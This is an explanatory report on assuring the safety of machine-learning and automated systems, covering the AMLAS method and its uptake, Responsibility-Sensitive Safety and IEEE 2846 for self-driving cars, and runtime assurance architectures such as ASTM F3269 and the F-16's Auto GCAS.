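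The available images fail some of these tests. They come from Germany, so the engineers remove signs that do not exist in Britain. They merge some wildlife warning signs into one class because they are too rare, and discard some of the surplus speed-limit signs. There are too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. Completeness is probably the hardest property to achieve, because the data must cover every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2. Six conditions with three or four settings each give 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones.

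In the fourth stage the developers train the model. They choose YOLO, a widely used object detector, and start from a network already trained for a self-driving truck. They log each decision and the reason for it. They train many candidates and test them on data kept for that purpose. They then weigh missed signs against false detections to choose among the candidates that meet the requirements.

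The fifth stage is verification, which uses data that played no part in development. The verification set does not have to be balanced, and it should over-represent difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. To find out how much fog makes the detector fail, the engineers add increasing amounts to the images, measured by a perturbation level ε, and plot the mAP at each level. In the paper's illustrative plot, the mAP falls below 0.90 once ε exceeds 0.5, so the detector violates MLR1 beyond that level. DeepCert, the tool that Paterson and colleagues propose for this test, can supply formal verification as well as test results.

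If the fog on the car's routes normally stays below 0.5, the engineers can argue that the detector is robust enough. If not, they may have to collect more foggy images or keep the car off the road in thick fog. Someone also has to establish what 0.5 means in metres of visibility, and whether the artificial fog blurs a sign the way real fog does. The number is useful because a reviewer can trace it back through MLR1 and SR1 to the hazard of the car failing to stop.

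The sixth stage puts the model into the car. The example car's computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the model's weights less precisely. This may make the detector perform worse, so the engineers repeat the verification tests on that computer. They also plan how to monitor the detector in service and what the car should do when the detector stops meeting its requirements, such as switching to another component.

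### The uptake record

Much of the evidence comes from the programme or from evaluators it engaged. Researchers whom Lloyd's Register Foundation describes as independent evaluators produced the programme's December 2022 impact review, but the foundation was paying for most of the programme. Some evidence comes from other bodies. NHS Digital, then the technology arm of England's health service, published *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*. Guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) compares its objectives for autonomous systems with those of AMLAS.

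The table grades each item by the highest level of adoption it documents. A research study that applies AMLAS does not count as uptake.

| Item | Level of adoption | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 citations of 178 papers by 2022 | Cited by researchers | The count covers the whole programme, not just AMLAS |
| 1,200 downloads in 29 countries by 2022 | None | People can download guidance and never use it |
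| Reference in BS 30440, a British standard on AI in healthcare | Named in a standard | A reference alone does not oblige anyone to use the method |
| NHS supplementary guidance | Named in guidance | It helps people who are applying AMLAS, which is different from telling them to apply it |
| SCSC guidance | Named in guidance | It maps one set of objectives to the other |
| Workshops at Bosch, the car-parts supplier | None | Attendance does not show that the company changed a procedure |
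| Sepsis treatment | Research study | The work concerned a decision-support system, not a release decision |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Research study | The evaluation relied on simulation |
| Wildfire-detecting satellite | Research study with a company | The mission was simulated |
| Prostate cancer diagnosis | Used on a system in clinical use | One product, reported by York |

The downloads do show growing interest. In February 2022, the University of York's *AAIP annual review 2021* (2022) reported around 700 downloads in 18 countries.

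The sepsis study applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The first two stages were the hardest, because sepsis is so uncertain that nobody had a ready definition of an unsafe recommendation. Clinicians, machine-learning developers and safety engineers had to write the unsafe scenarios together, then derive safety requirements from them, including constraints on how the model learned. The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, whereas AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning from labelled examples.

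The satellite study came closest to a company adopting the method. Hawkins and others applied all six stages to a wildfire alert system with two main hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm. Murray Ireland of the space company Craft Prospect, quoted in the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, reports that the company first used AMLAS on a simulated mission and is now using it on other space technologies. A named engineer's account of repeated use is better evidence than download counts, but Craft Prospect had worked with the programme, and the quotation appears on a page that promotes AMLAS.

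Paterson and colleagues give more weight to the braking study by Borg and colleagues because they consider it independent. Borg and colleagues produced a safety case for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and found the repeated passes through the stages important. An independent team can evidently follow the guidance, but the study doesn't show whether the result is worth the work for a carmaker.

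The prostate cancer tool is the strongest case. By 2025 it was in both clinical trials and clinical use, and problems during deployment led the team to reopen its hazard analysis. One new hazard was that the tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of it on the tissue map. A test that counted only correct and incorrect diagnoses would have missed this. The account shows that the safety analysis of a real product changed, but not that AMLAS determined the product's design or release.

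According to a defence scientist, AMLAS influenced a guide that does not cite it. Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory, wrote *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* as a simple guide for the people it works with. Its contents are consistent with the scientist's account, with separate chapters on the assurance of requirements, data, algorithms and integration, in much the same order as the stages of AMLAS. But anyone following a model from specification to installation might have chosen the same chapters, so the main evidence is the scientist's statement.

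### The link to ISO/PAS 8800

Paterson and colleagues also say that AMLAS supported ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI in safety-related functions. ISO published it in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that AI has too many applications and changes too fast for detailed requirements on processes or products. The specification therefore concentrates on helping each project create its own assurance argument.

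AMLAS is based on the same idea and follows a similar sequence of work. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises the specification's life cycle as beginning with an assurance argument and safety requirements, then moving to data management and model development.

However, AMLAS is not named in the introduction or in the headings of the clauses and annexes. The related publications listed in the introduction are all ISO or ISO/IEC documents, and the introduction traces the concepts to an annex of ISO 21448 and to ISO/TS 5083, a document on automated driving. The closest match to AMLAS is Annex B, an informative annex that gives an example of an assurance argument. In the August 2024 draft, that annex contained an argument pattern for supervised machine learning and a section on "assurance claim points", places in an argument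 where engineers attach reasons for confidence. AMLAS also uses these points, but they are part of Goal Structuring Notation, so they could have come from there.

The connection through people is easier to document. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) is the British Standards Institution's (BSI) worked example for the specification, published a month after it. Hawkins is an author of AMLAS and belongs to the BSI committee that mirrors the responsible ISO subcommittee. The BSI example uses the same stop-sign detector, with the same limits of 95% of frames, 80 metres and 1.2 metres. An engineer who learns ISO/PAS 8800 from the BSI example will also learn much of AMLAS, perhaps without hearing its name.

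The report also quotes binding requirements from the specification. For example, engineers must trace each AI safety requirement to its origin and justify that the chosen technology can meet it. The quoted clauses on safety requirements and design do not prescribe AMLAS. An AMLAS safety case would help to meet them, but so would another well-documented argument. Citing AMLAS in the specification's bibliography would not make it mandatory. The evidence suggests that AMLAS probably influenced the specification through one of the authors, but not that carmakers must use it.

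The specification may soon change. The catalogue of the Serbian standards institute, ISS, lists it as due for revision and a proposed second part as abandoned in March 2026.

### Criticism and recent use

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which proposes its own approach, objects that AMLAS concentrates on assurance during development and includes too little on run-time monitoring or models that adapt after release. The sixth stage of AMLAS does require monitoring, so the objection is partly unfair. But Paterson and colleagues themselves ask how to build monitors that keep the requirements and test evidence valid through a product's life, and they leave continuous assurance to future work.

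A criticism of ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to AMLAS. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the specification assumes someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that existing standards do not provide this division for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. The argument for AMLAS's first stage likewise explicitly assumes that the system safety process has identified the component's safety requirements. The 95% figure in the stop-sign example therefore depends on an analysis that AMLAS does not supply. AMLAS's developers recommend combining it with guidance for the whole system, including another York method called SACE.

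Newer kinds of AI are a further problem. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument for a language model in a vehicle, with delayed steering as the hazard, and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. AMLAS was not designed for language models either, since its developers are mainly concerned with conventional models such as image classifiers. AMLAS has now been adapted for reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) demonstrates the adaptation on a running example and leaves applying it to a physical robot for later work.

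At an undersea defence technology conference in April 2026, Rajiv Murali, a product safety engineer at Thales, presented work on aligning the assurance of naval cameras and other optical sensors with AMLAS. The programme for the talk, UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026), describes assurance that becomes stricter as people supervise the system less closely. The talk is evidence of industrial interest in AMLAS five years after its publication, but its title describes an evaluation rather than routine use.

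AMLAS suits organisations that already write safety cases, because it extends an argument they would have to make anyway and uses a notation many of them know. Machine-learning developers have more extra work, because they must produce and maintain a long chain of records. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy offers a prototype tool to help with this, but it runs in Microsoft Visio, a drawing program, rather than in the software developers use to train models.

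The benefit of AMLAS remains hard to quantify. Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were still evaluating the method's feasibility and effectiveness through case studies, and they left larger real-world deployments to future work. Their paper does not compare AMLAS with a simpler baseline, such as a good checklist and an independent test set. A manager deciding whether to pay for all eighteen activities still can't compare the cost with a measured saving or reduction in risk.

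## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a company's formula that became the starting point of a standard

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for checking whether a self-driving car is driving carefully enough, whatever software chooses its route and speed. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published the model in 2017, the year Intel bought the company. Unlike the university behind AMLAS, which needed companies to try its method, Mobileye wanted its competitors and regulators to accept RSS.

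Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin by arguing that it is difficult to prove a car safe by driving it. They put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and assume that society will want a machine to be a thousand times safer. Testing whether a car meets that target would take about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles at 30 miles an hour, and a developer who then changed one line of the planning software would have to start again. Even that much driving would be weak evidence, because a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours still has roughly a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without one. They argue that simulation does not solve the problem either, because a simulator that predicts accidents well for one version of the software may miss how people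 react to an odd manoeuvre by the next version.

They do not promise a car that is never in an accident. On a busy motorway, a car with others on every side can do nothing to stop one of them hitting it. RSS instead requires that the car never cause an accident, and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. This is their interpretation of the "duty of care" in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. In plain words, the five rules are:

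- Keep far enough back to avoid hitting the vehicle in front.
- Leave other drivers enough room when changing lanes.
- Give way to a driver who takes your right of way.
- Take extra care where something could be hidden from view.
- Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

### Deriving the following distance

The first rule shows how the method works. Suppose two cars are travelling in the same lane and the front one suddenly brakes as hard as RSS assumes it can. The rear car needs a response time *t* before it starts to brake. In the worst case it is accelerating at a rate *a* during that time, so from an initial speed *v* it covers *vt* + ½*at*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *at*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and covers another (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) before it stops. The front car, starting at speed *u* and braking at a rate of at most *c*, stops after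 *u*²/(2*c*). The gap has to make up the difference:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*)

If the result is negative, the formula sets the minimum gap to zero.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 30 metres a second (108 km/h). The rear car responds in half a second and may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then. The front car is assumed to brake at up to 8 m/s². The table compares two assumptions about the rear car's brakes.

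| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel during its response time | 15.25 m | 15.25 m |
| Rear car's travel while braking from 31 m/s | 120.1 m | 80.1 m |
| Front car's stopping distance | 56.25 m | 56.25 m |
| Minimum gap | 79.1 m | 39.1 m |

The better brakes halve the gap. The two-second rule would give 60 metres at this speed, so the formula can give a longer or shorter gap than the rule, depending on the brakes.

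When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS prescribes a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, then must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. RSS sets the minimum distance so that this response always avoids a collision. Each dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, and the next can only begin from a safe gap, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can prove by induction that the rear car never hits the front one. The car repeats the calculation for every vehicle around it and follows the strictest limit, so it does not have to analyse all their possible movements together.

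*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the proof by computer. It describes RSS in the language of KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and proves that cars following the rules will not collide longitudinally, that is, along the lane.

### What the proof takes for granted

The mathematics doesn't determine whether to assign the rear car's brakes a 4 or a 6, or how hard the car in front might brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this. If the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, the proof fails and there may be an accident. A developer can reduce that risk by assuming a higher maximum, but the car will then drive more cautiously. With an infinite value, it would treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and in the example it would need 135 metres with the weaker brakes and 95 with the stronger ones.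 They propose that regulators set reasonable values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the choice as a culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness, which a developer can adjust to local expectations.

The most detailed technical criticism came from a project that Intel joined. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk of Edge Case Research, a safety company in Pittsburgh, and Jack Weast of Intel set out to check and improve RSS. They found that the formula compares only where the two cars finally stop, so it can miss a collision that happens before they stop.

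Suppose both cars are again travelling at 30 metres a second, but the rear car can now brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4. The formula gives a negative number, which implies that the cars could safely drive with no gap between them. But the gap shrinks by 0.75 metres during the rear car's response time. The rear car is then 3 metres a second faster, and closes another 1.1 metres before the speeds match, so it needs a gap of 1.9 metres. The original proof is valid, but it assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, which is not always true in real traffic. Koopman and colleagues supply an extended formula that covers these cases.

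Their other objections are harder to fix with algebra. Braking depends on the tyres, the road surface, the slope and the curve, and any of these can change while the car is slowing down. A self-driving car cannot detect whether the car in front has upgraded brakes, and it may not have accurate information about its own, which can overheat, wear or get wet. In the first example, suppose the self-driving car follows at 39 metres on the assumption that it can brake at 6 m/s², but its wet brakes deliver only 4 m/s². It would obey every rule and still hit the stationary car in front at about 64 km/h. Assuming the worst conditions everywhere would avoid this, but a car that always kept the gap needed on an icy hill would be of little use.

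Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions a car may meet into many small regions, such as a flat dry road or an icy slope, and proving safety separately in each. The car could then follow closely in good conditions and leave more room in bad ones. This is a sensible way to recover some usefulness, but it shifts the uncertainty to whether the car correctly recognises which region it is in.

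A self-driving car also has to detect the other cars around it. The 2017 paper treats sensing as a separate problem and proposes independent sensor systems, so that more than one would have to fail to cause a crash. It estimates that this design could be validated with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, down from its starting figure of a billion. That estimate depends on how independent the failures are, since fog or low sun can affect several sensors at once.

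Mobileye and Intel mostly responded to criticism of RSS by inviting more discussion. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, described RSS as a catalyst for discussion between companies and regulators and welcomed the questions it had raised. Elli and Weast (2021), in *Towards a Formal Model for Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicle Decision-Making*, reviewed the leading research that followed, including proposed enhancements, analyses of the parameters and ways to account for uncertain perception. There was enough research to fill a survey within four years, a sign of considerable academic attention.

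### From a formal model to a list of assumptions

In a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Intel's Weast presented RSS as an objective, technology-neutral benchmark that regulators could use to assess how safely a vehicle drives. A formal standard was the obvious way for Intel to establish RSS as that benchmark.

In late 2019 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that also publishes standards, approved a proposal for a standard titled "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making" and named Weast to lead the working group. Intel would bring RSS as the starting point, according to the announcement carried by Semiconductor Digest.

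By mid-2020 the title had changed to "Assumptions for Models in Safety-Related Automated Vehicle Behavior". According to an IEEE status report (2020), the group had revised its project request, elected a vice chair from Waymo and a secretary from Uber, and set up a task force to survey existing models, including RSS, Nvidia's Safety Force Field and Rulebooks. The group still planned to define one example model that conformed to the standard. The published standard instead has a set of examples showing how developers could use the assumptions.

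The result, IEEE 2846-2022, appeared on 22 April 2022, as the IEEE (2022) catalogue records. The changes from the original proposal were substantial:

| | Proposal in 2019 | Standard in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Main content | A formal mathematical model for a vehicle's decisions | A minimum set of assumptions about other road users |
| Place of RSS | Starting point | One of several models the group reviewed |
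| Numerical values | Local governments could adjust the model | The standard names the quantities to limit but leaves the limits open |
| Checking a vehicle | A test method and tools to assess conformance | Examples of verification methods, with no pass mark |
| Expected or actual publication | Within a year | More than two years later |

The working group's slides from January 2022, published by IEEE (2022), give examples of the assumptions. When a self-driving car follows another vehicle, its developer must consider a maximum braking rate for that vehicle. When a pedestrian is crossing, the developer must consider a maximum walking or running speed, how quickly the person might turn, and a response time. The standard treats cyclists and other vehicles in the same way, and includes junctions where a building or a parked bus hides part of the road. Only these assumptions are normative, while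 the shared features of the different safety models, the verification methods and the worked examples are informative.

A developer who must "consider" a limit still has to choose its value. The group reviewed thirty technical documents to help, but the values in them cover a wide range. For pedestrians near junctions, one source gave an average speed of 1.5 metres a second, while the highest running speed in the review was 12.4, about as fast as the best Olympic sprinters. A car that assumed someone could run out at that speed from behind any parked van would have to drive very slowly through town. The same slides describe IEEE 2846 as the only standard that "provides a framework for acceptable risk", which is generous, since the standard sets neither the limits nor a pass mark.

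The standard also excludes errors in perception and prediction and, according to IEEE's page for the working group, does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE 3321-2024, a later recommended practice, gives guidance on finding and validating suitable values but does not impose any.

The scope probably changed in large part because of who was voting. Fierce Sensors' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* reports that about thirty organisations, including Waymo, Zoox, Uber, Ford and Nvidia, took part with one vote each. Several had their own ways of judging safe driving and little reason to make a competitor's formula the official one. Mobileye and Nvidia had been open rivals since 2019, when Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, accused Nvidia of copying RSS in its Safety Force Field. At the time, Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on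 Mobileye RSS* suggested that the standard might vindicate RSS. The group eventually treated RSS and Safety Force Field as contributions to be compared.

Weast's account in the Fierce Sensors interview is more positive. He recalled that the members had to give up on perfect safety, which would restrict automated cars to 5 miles an hour or keep them off the road. They could agree that every driver relies on assumptions about other people, and that companies should share a minimum set of these assumptions. This was also the central idea of the 2017 paper. So Mobileye persuaded an industry committee to adopt its framing of the problem but not its formula, and the committee left the numbers for someone else to decide.

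Intel's formal leadership ended soon afterwards. By June 2022, Weast had stepped down for a new position at Intel, and Francesca Favaro of Waymo had become acting chair (IEEE, 2022). By January 2023, the three listed officers came from Uber, Waymo and Zoox (IEEE, 2023). The group later produced an amendment and the guidance on values, so the standard did not depend on its original sponsor to survive.

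### Who uses the model and the standard

The best-documented user of RSS is the company that invented it. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that RSS was running in the Intel and Mobileye test fleet of fully automated vehicles. That is routine use on real cars, but the paper has an Intel co-author and describes a test fleet from seven years ago.

Baidu, a Chinese technology company, is the clearest example of adoption outside Intel. Intel released RSS as open-source software, and Baidu built it into Apollo, its platform for developing self-driving vehicles. Intel's notes on the software, *C++ Library for Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, describe it as "already integrated and used" in Apollo. But this doesn't establish whether RSS is active in the vehicles that carry passengers.

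The software also implements only part of the model. It handles following, lane changes, many junctions and pedestrians, but not hidden road users or evasive manoeuvres, the subjects of the fourth and fifth rules. Developers must convert sensor data into a list of objects before the software can check anything, then make the vehicle obey the resulting limits. Intel stopped maintaining the library and archived it in August 2025, so other companies can no longer count on Intel for fixes. Because anyone can still copy and develop the code, this does not show that Baidu or Mobileye abandoned RSS.

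Researchers can experiment with RSS in the driving simulator CARLA without writing their own version of it. According to CARLA's *RSS* documentation, the simulator supplies the inputs and applies the resulting limits automatically.

Other reported adoptions were only plans. Intel (2019) announced in January that the French car-parts supplier Valeo had agreed to work on standards based on RSS, and that the Chinese standards body China ITS had approved a proposal to use it as the basis for a safety standard. By the end of that year, Tom's Hardware was listing Valeo and China's transport ministry among the parties that had "adopted" RSS. Agreeing to work on standards does not mean using RSS in cars, and a proposal can change a great deal between approval and publication, as Intel's experience at IEEE shows.

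RSS also appears in *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a white paper by Intel and ten other companies, including BMW and Daimler. According to Mobileye, ISO took up the paper as a technical report. That puts RSS at the level of being named in guidance.

Use of IEEE 2846 is even harder to trace. Members of the working group presumably know the standard well, but a company can vote for a standard and never apply it. An IEEE white paper explains to developers how several safety models could use the standard's assumptions, but it doesn't show that any developer has changed a design because of the standard.

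### The driver models that regulators chose

Regulators, like Mobileye, need to say which collisions a good driver would have avoided. They often use a reference driver, a simple model of how a capable person would react. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, in which the car steers and brakes by itself within its lane, uses its own criteria and does not rely on RSS.

*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares four reference drivers, two of them taken directly from the regulation. The first is based on a requirement to avoid a collision if the time left before impact is above a threshold. Once the time falls below that threshold, the modelled car waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². The second, called the careful and competent human driver, lifts a foot off the accelerator, which slows the car slightly, and then brakes, with the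 deceleration rising steadily to 7.59 m/s² over about 0.6 seconds. RSS is the third model, included as a research baseline.

The fourth, the Fuzzy Safety Model, is the closest to RSS in approach. It rates danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of drawing a sharp line between safe and dangerous, and the car starts to brake as soon as the rating is above zero. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) follows Regulation No. 157 in setting the model's parameters, which include a response time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking at 4 m/s², maximum braking at 6 m/s², and a front car that brakes at up to 7 m/s². In the RSS formula, these values give a gap of 71 metres with comfortable braking and 33 metres with maximum braking, for two cars travelling at 30 m/s and no acceleration during the response time. Most of the difference between a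 cautious and a bold driver again comes from the braking figure, but here that figure is set by a regulation.

According to the IEEE slides, German rules for automated vehicles give a different figure, allowing a developer to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². This would increase the gaps in the first worked example from 79 and 39 metres to 90 and 50. Regulators have therefore started to set the assumptions, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked, but without adopting their model or using the same numbers everywhere.

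Companies have also kept their own models. Nvidia has the Safety Force Field, and Waymo compares its vehicles with a modelled driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. A company can fit such a model to its own data and defend it to a regulator without waiting for its competitors to agree.

The newest international rules make that easier. The UN regulation on automated driving systems, adopted on 24 June 2026 according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), has the broad scope that Intel once hoped RSS would serve. UN News (2026) reports that it requires automated systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. But it relies more on evidence such as the manufacturer's safety case than on strict pass-fail tests, as a Japanese delegate explained in the session records attached to GlobalAutoRegs'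 *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

Someone still has to define a competent driver. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies a competent driver's level of safety. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers could take different approaches, some based on a reference driver and others on behaviour. Under such guidance, Mobileye could base its explanation on RSS and cite IEEE 2846 for the assumptions, while Waymo or Nvidia could use a different model.

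## Runtime assurance in aircraft: a simple backup controller watches a complex one

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety limits what a car may do, regardless of which software plans its route. Aircraft engineers use a more general version of this idea, called runtime assurance. A complex controller flies the aircraft while a simple monitor tracks its flight. If the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup controller.

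The complex controller may be a neural network, a program that adapts in flight, or a human pilot. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain that engineers might not want to rely on it because commercial aviation has to guard against any dangerous failure expected more than about once in a billion flight hours, and they often cannot prove before flight that a neural network will behave safely. With runtime assurance, engineers concentrate their verification on the monitor, the switch and the backup, and need not repeat it whenever the complex controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the complex controller, because the backup is meant for emergencies.

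### How command changes hands

Many times a second, the monitor reads the aircraft's position and speed and the complex controller's proposed command. It predicts where that command would take the aircraft and checks whether the backup could still bring it back to safety from there. If so, the monitor passes the command through unchanged; otherwise, the backup takes over.

This test is stricter than checking whether the aircraft is still inside its limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop. The monitor has to keep the aircraft out of similar states, where a crash is already unavoidable. It accepts only commands that leave the aircraft in a recoverable state, and the backup replaces the first command that would not. An aircraft that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays recoverable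 however badly the complex controller behaves, provided that the monitor's model of the aircraft is accurate.

Engineers can work out in advance which states the backup can recover from. This leaves the onboard computer little to do, but the calculation becomes intractable for complicated aircraft. Alternatively, the computer can repeatedly simulate the backup's manoeuvre during the flight, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it has to simulate.

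Suppose a hypothetical fixed-wing delivery drone is descending at a speed *v* of 20 metres a second. Its backup levels the wings and pulls up. This takes effect after a delay *t* of half a second and then slows the descent at a rate *a* of 5 m/s². With a margin *m* of 15 metres for errors in the map and the altimeter, the backup must start when the height *h* falls to

*h* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*

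The drone loses 10 metres during the delay and 40 while pulling up, so the backup must start at 65 metres. The table compares this with a later and an earlier start, on the assumption that an attentive operator would pull up at 80 metres.

| Backup starts at | Time left before the last possible moment | Lowest point | Lowest point if a heavy load cuts *a* to 4 m/s² | Interrupts the attentive operator |
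|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | None | 0 m | Hits the ground at 9 m/s | No |
| 65 m | 0.75 s | 15 m | 5 m | No |
| 110 m | 3 s | 60 m | 50 m | Yes, on every such descent |

Starting the backup as early as possible is safest if the operator leaves the system on, but after a week of needless interruptions the operator may well turn it off. A fixed minimum height would not work either, because the height at which the backup must start depends on speed. At 40 metres a second it must start at 195 metres, while at 10 metres a second it can wait until 30 metres. A fixed minimum of 65 metres would therefore start the backup too late to prevent a crash in a steep dive, and earlier than necessary in a gentle approach.

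The engineers must also decide when to return control to the complex controller. If the monitor does this as soon as the danger has passed, the drone levels off at 15 metres and a faulty controller immediately pushes it down again, causing a series of short dives and recoveries. A "latched" system avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a climb to 100 metres or a decision by the operator.

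### From the Simplex architecture to ASTM F3269

Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues called this arrangement the Simplex architecture in a 1998 conference paper on upgrading control software while it runs. Sha developed the idea in a 2001 article, "Using simplicity to control complexity". Academic variants followed, including Neural Simplex and a component-based version. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues has more than 200 references, though not all of them concern runtime assurance.

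One variant, described in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), drops the requirement for a verified backup. The backup proposes a sequence of commands, and the system accepts a new sequence only after checking that it would keep the aircraft safe permanently. If the check fails, the aircraft can follow the last sequence that passed. The paper tests this on a group of simulated aircraft that fly across a circle and would otherwise collide in the middle. The backup in this test is adapted from a collision-avoidance system that researchers have mostly analysed for two aircraft, so neither controller is reliable on its own.

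The path from these papers to a standard is unusually easy to follow because the people who revised the standard described it. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues start with the papers of 1998 and 2001. They then cite a 2013 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which applied the term "run time assurance" to the architecture, and a 2015 study that included a safety case for certifying such a system. ASTM, an American standards organisation, published the first edition of F3269 for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and the current one in 2021. Some of the cited researchers also helped with the revision, so the drafters were partly crediting people they worked with. Even so, their account is better evidence than a bibliography because they say which ideas affected the requirements.

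F3269 defines the parts of the architecture and leaves their design to the manufacturer. The monitor, switch and backup must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. There must also be a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe for every condition in which the complex function is to operate. If either is missing, the manufacturer must develop it or rule out flying in that condition.

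The status of F3269 with aviation authorities is less clear. According to ASTM's scope statement, the first edition was meant to help applicants give authorities evidence that a drone's behaviour stays within bounds. The introduction published by ASTM (2021) says that when the practice was developed, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. ASTM "anticipated" that the current edition would provide a means to accept functions that have been difficult to certify. These statements show what the committee hoped authorities would do, but they do not establish that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or its European counterpart generally accepts the standard. An FAA software specialist co-wrote the drafters' paper and contributed an example to the standard, but this does not commit the FAA to accepting it.

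Nagarajan and colleagues see a possible use for F3269 in Europe's "specific" category, in which the requirements for a drone depend on the risk of its mission. A monitor that keeps the drone inside a permitted area can reduce that risk. The German Aerospace Center used this approach in a feasibility study of low-altitude cargo flights. F3269 is a published standard with a plausible route to regulatory use, but it is not a requirement.

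### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The best-known system of this kind protects human pilots. A fighter pilot in a tight turn can lose consciousness or lose track of which way is up, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force figures quoted in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It uses the aircraft's position and performance and a stored terrain map to continually predict the path a recovery would take. When that path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The system is latched, meaning it keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

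In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor, in another jet, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as Hobbs and colleagues recount.

Development took nearly three decades of research, according to Lockheed Martin. Work on the upgrade that entered service began in 2007, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System*, and flight tests started in 2009. Air Combat Command reports that by the autumn of 2010 the system had made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure. The F-16 fleet began to receive it in September 2014, and more than 600 aircraft had it by 2016.

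Accidents and money both helped the case for Auto GCAS. A pilot and a photographer from the test community at Edwards Air Force Base died in a crash in 2001, and a later squadron commander, quoted by Air Force Reserve Command, thought the system could have saved them. Air Combat Command credits the approval to research by the analyst Mapes, who concluded that every dollar spent on the system would preserve $65 worth of aircraft. The Air Force could also add it to jets with suitable digital computers through a software update, without redesigning them. Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government employees, credits NASA's Mark Skoog with seeing the project through to operation and quotes a former senior Air Force official praising his ability to change culture.

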